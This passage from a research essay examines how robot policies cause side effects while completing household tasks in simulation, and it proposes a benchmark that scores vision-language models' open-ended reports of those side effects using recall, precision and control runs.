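None of these summaries would include a gently opened drawer or a harmless drip. Researchers could add a rule for each, as *VoLo* does with its invariant checks, but they would have to think of each case first. A complete reference list therefore has to come from the simulator's full record of every object.

### Completed tasks with something broken

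These records show how often a robot completes a task and still causes harm. The table gives percentages of all runs. GR00T and π0.5 are general-purpose robot policies.

| Test | Policy | Completed | Completed without recorded harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | GR00T | 92 | 4 |
| Switch on a stove | GR00T | 88 | 8 |
| Move an object from counter to microwave | GR00T | 20 | 20 |
| 80 tasks, clean scenes | π0.5 | 70 | 66 |
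| 80 tasks, cluttered scenes | π0.5 | 61 | 48 |
| 200 tasks with written safety rules | π0.5 | 32 | 30 |

The rows use different definitions of harm, so they can't be ranked against each other. The first three come from Balaji and colleagues, who count any damage. Health covers the robot's arm as well as the objects, so some of the damage may be to the robot. They report 30 runs per task, but every percentage is a multiple of four, which fits 25 runs. If there were 25, GR00T opened the microwave door in 23 of them, but only once without damage.

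Failed runs can cause more damage than successful ones. When GR00T moved an object to the microwave, no successful run caused damage, yet health averaged 29 out of 100 over all runs. If health stayed at 100 in the 20% of runs that succeeded, it averaged about 12 in the rest. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern for collisions. Runs that succeeded with a collision made up 9% of the total for both single-step tasks and tasks of two to four steps, but runs that failed with a collision rose from 10% on the single-step tasks to 23% on the longer ones. The owner may therefore have the most to clean up after a failure, and an explanation of why the robot failed could leave out all of the damage.

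Inaction can look like safety. Before fine-tuning, the policies tested by Peng and colleagues broke no rules in 78% to 83% of runs, but in many of those runs they never touched a relevant object. The researchers separate the two effects with a simple product:

share of runs with a violation = share in which the robot touches an object × share of those with a violation

For π0.5, the overall rate of rule-breaking was 0.41 × 0.54 = 0.22 before fine-tuning and 0.84 × 0.21 = 0.18 afterwards. The fine-tuned policy was much less likely to break a rule once it started work, but it started work twice as often, so the overall rate fell only slightly. The fine-tuned policies broke a safety rule in 6% to 21% of their successful runs.

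### Who moved it

A record of side effects also has to exclude changes that the robot didn't cause. In *IS-Bench* this is easy because nothing moves unless the robot moves it. Lu and colleagues list the absence of people as a limitation. It does limit how well the benchmark can predict a robot's behavior in a home, but it also means that every change can be attributed to the robot.

Peng and colleagues don't hold a policy responsible for a rule violation that occurs before the robot has touched any relevant object, since something in the starting scene must have caused it. That works in a simulator without other people, but in a real kitchen, a housemate could knock over a glass after the robot had picked up a mug, and the robot would be held responsible under the same rule.

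Jena and colleagues simulate staff and visitors walking through the scene, so they measure the robot's own part in any close approach. The robot breaks the rule if its own movement closes the gap to a person by more than 5 millimetres while the two are within 30 centimetres of each other. If the person walks up to a stationary robot, the software logs the person as the cause. In some sub-tasks, however, the robot fails if the gap gets too small, regardless of who moved.

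The same idea could apply to objects. A simulator can record what touched the kettle before it moved and could label the change "robot" or "housemate" accordingly.

### A direct test of side-effect reports

None of the studies described here scores a VLM's open-ended list of a robot's side effects against records like these, though someone may have run such a test. Deng and colleagues compared a VLM's answers with recorded contacts, but asked only for a yes or no per run. Wei and colleagues scored open-ended lists for both omissions and invented items, but the pictures didn't come from robot tasks. The simulators above include accidents but score only the robot.

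The missing test would need runs in which the robot completed the task but also changed something else. Li and colleagues' cluttered scenes are a good source. π0.5 completed the task in 61% of 1,600 runs and did so without a collision in 48%, which leaves 13%, or about 200 runs, in which it completed the task but collided with something. Peng and colleagues' written rules would supply far fewer. Under standard conditions, π0.5's success rate was two percentage points higher than its safe success rate, a difference of about 12 of the 600 runs.

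For every run, the simulator would save the position, angle and condition of each object at the start and the end, including whether doors are open and taps are running. The difference between the two records is O, the set of observed changes. The reference list of side effects is O without the changes the task called for and any the robot didn't cause. The list should store measurements, not just yes or no, so researchers can score the same answers under different limits for what counts as a change.

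The VLM would receive the task and images from the start and end, taken by the same cameras. The request has to be open-ended, for example "List everything that changed, including changes the task did not call for," and shouldn't name the glass or the drawer. The results of *IS-Bench* suggest that a model might do much better when told exactly what to look for, but the owner of a kitchen can't supply those hints.

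Control runs, in which the robot completes the task and disturbs nothing, are just as important. The correct list of side effects for these runs is empty. Peng and colleagues have released 8,000 demonstrations, recorded by five cameras, in which the robot completed the task without breaking a rule. Many might serve as controls, but each would need checking against the stored positions, since a plate can slide several centimetres without dropping or toppling.

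An entry in the model's list would count as correct if it named the right object and the right kind of change. "The glass moved" might earn partial credit for a glass on its side, if that rule was set in advance. Scoring should exclude correct statements about the requested change, such as "the mug is in the sink", because counting them as false positives would lower a model's precision for describing the task accurately.

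Recall and precision need separate scores, and the control runs need their own score. In an invented example, a test has 50 disturbed runs with two side effects each and 50 control runs. A model finds 60 of the 100 side effects and adds an average of 0.4 false entries per run, whether or not anything was disturbed.

| Runs included | Real side effects reported | False entries | Recall | Precision |
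|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 disturbed | 60 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 50 disturbed, 50 controls | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 disturbed, 90 controls | 12 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.23 |

The three rows use the same model and differ only in the mix of runs. The last row is probably closest to a home with a careful robot. Publishing the number of false entries per control run would let readers calculate the precision for whatever mix they expect. It would also expose a model that always returned an empty list, which would do perfectly on the controls but have a recall of zero.

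Some variations of the test would show why a model misses side effects. A simulator can calculate how much of each object is visible in each picture, so researchers could compute recall once for all side effects and once for only the visible ones. If a model finds 40% of the first group and 80% of the second, better cameras would help more than a better model. Asking about each object by name would test whether the model can see a change when directed to it. Replacing the pictures with blank images would show how much the model guesses from the task description, as it did for one model in *ViPlan*. Adding frames from the middle of the run would measure what the before and after pictures leave out.

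In a test with only 100 side effects, a recall of 0.60 would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. With 400, the margin would be about 5 points. Both margins assume that the side effects are independent, but a single sweep of the arm can knock over three glasses, so the real margins would be wider.

Simulated kitchens also lack many of the shadows, reflections and slight camera movements that cause false reports in real kitchens, so the tests would need a smaller set of real runs as well. Someone would photograph and measure the room before and after each task, open the cupboards, check the tap and look behind the toaster. For a few dozen runs, this would take a few days of tedious work and produce a reference list of changes that doesn't depend on what the robot's cameras captured.
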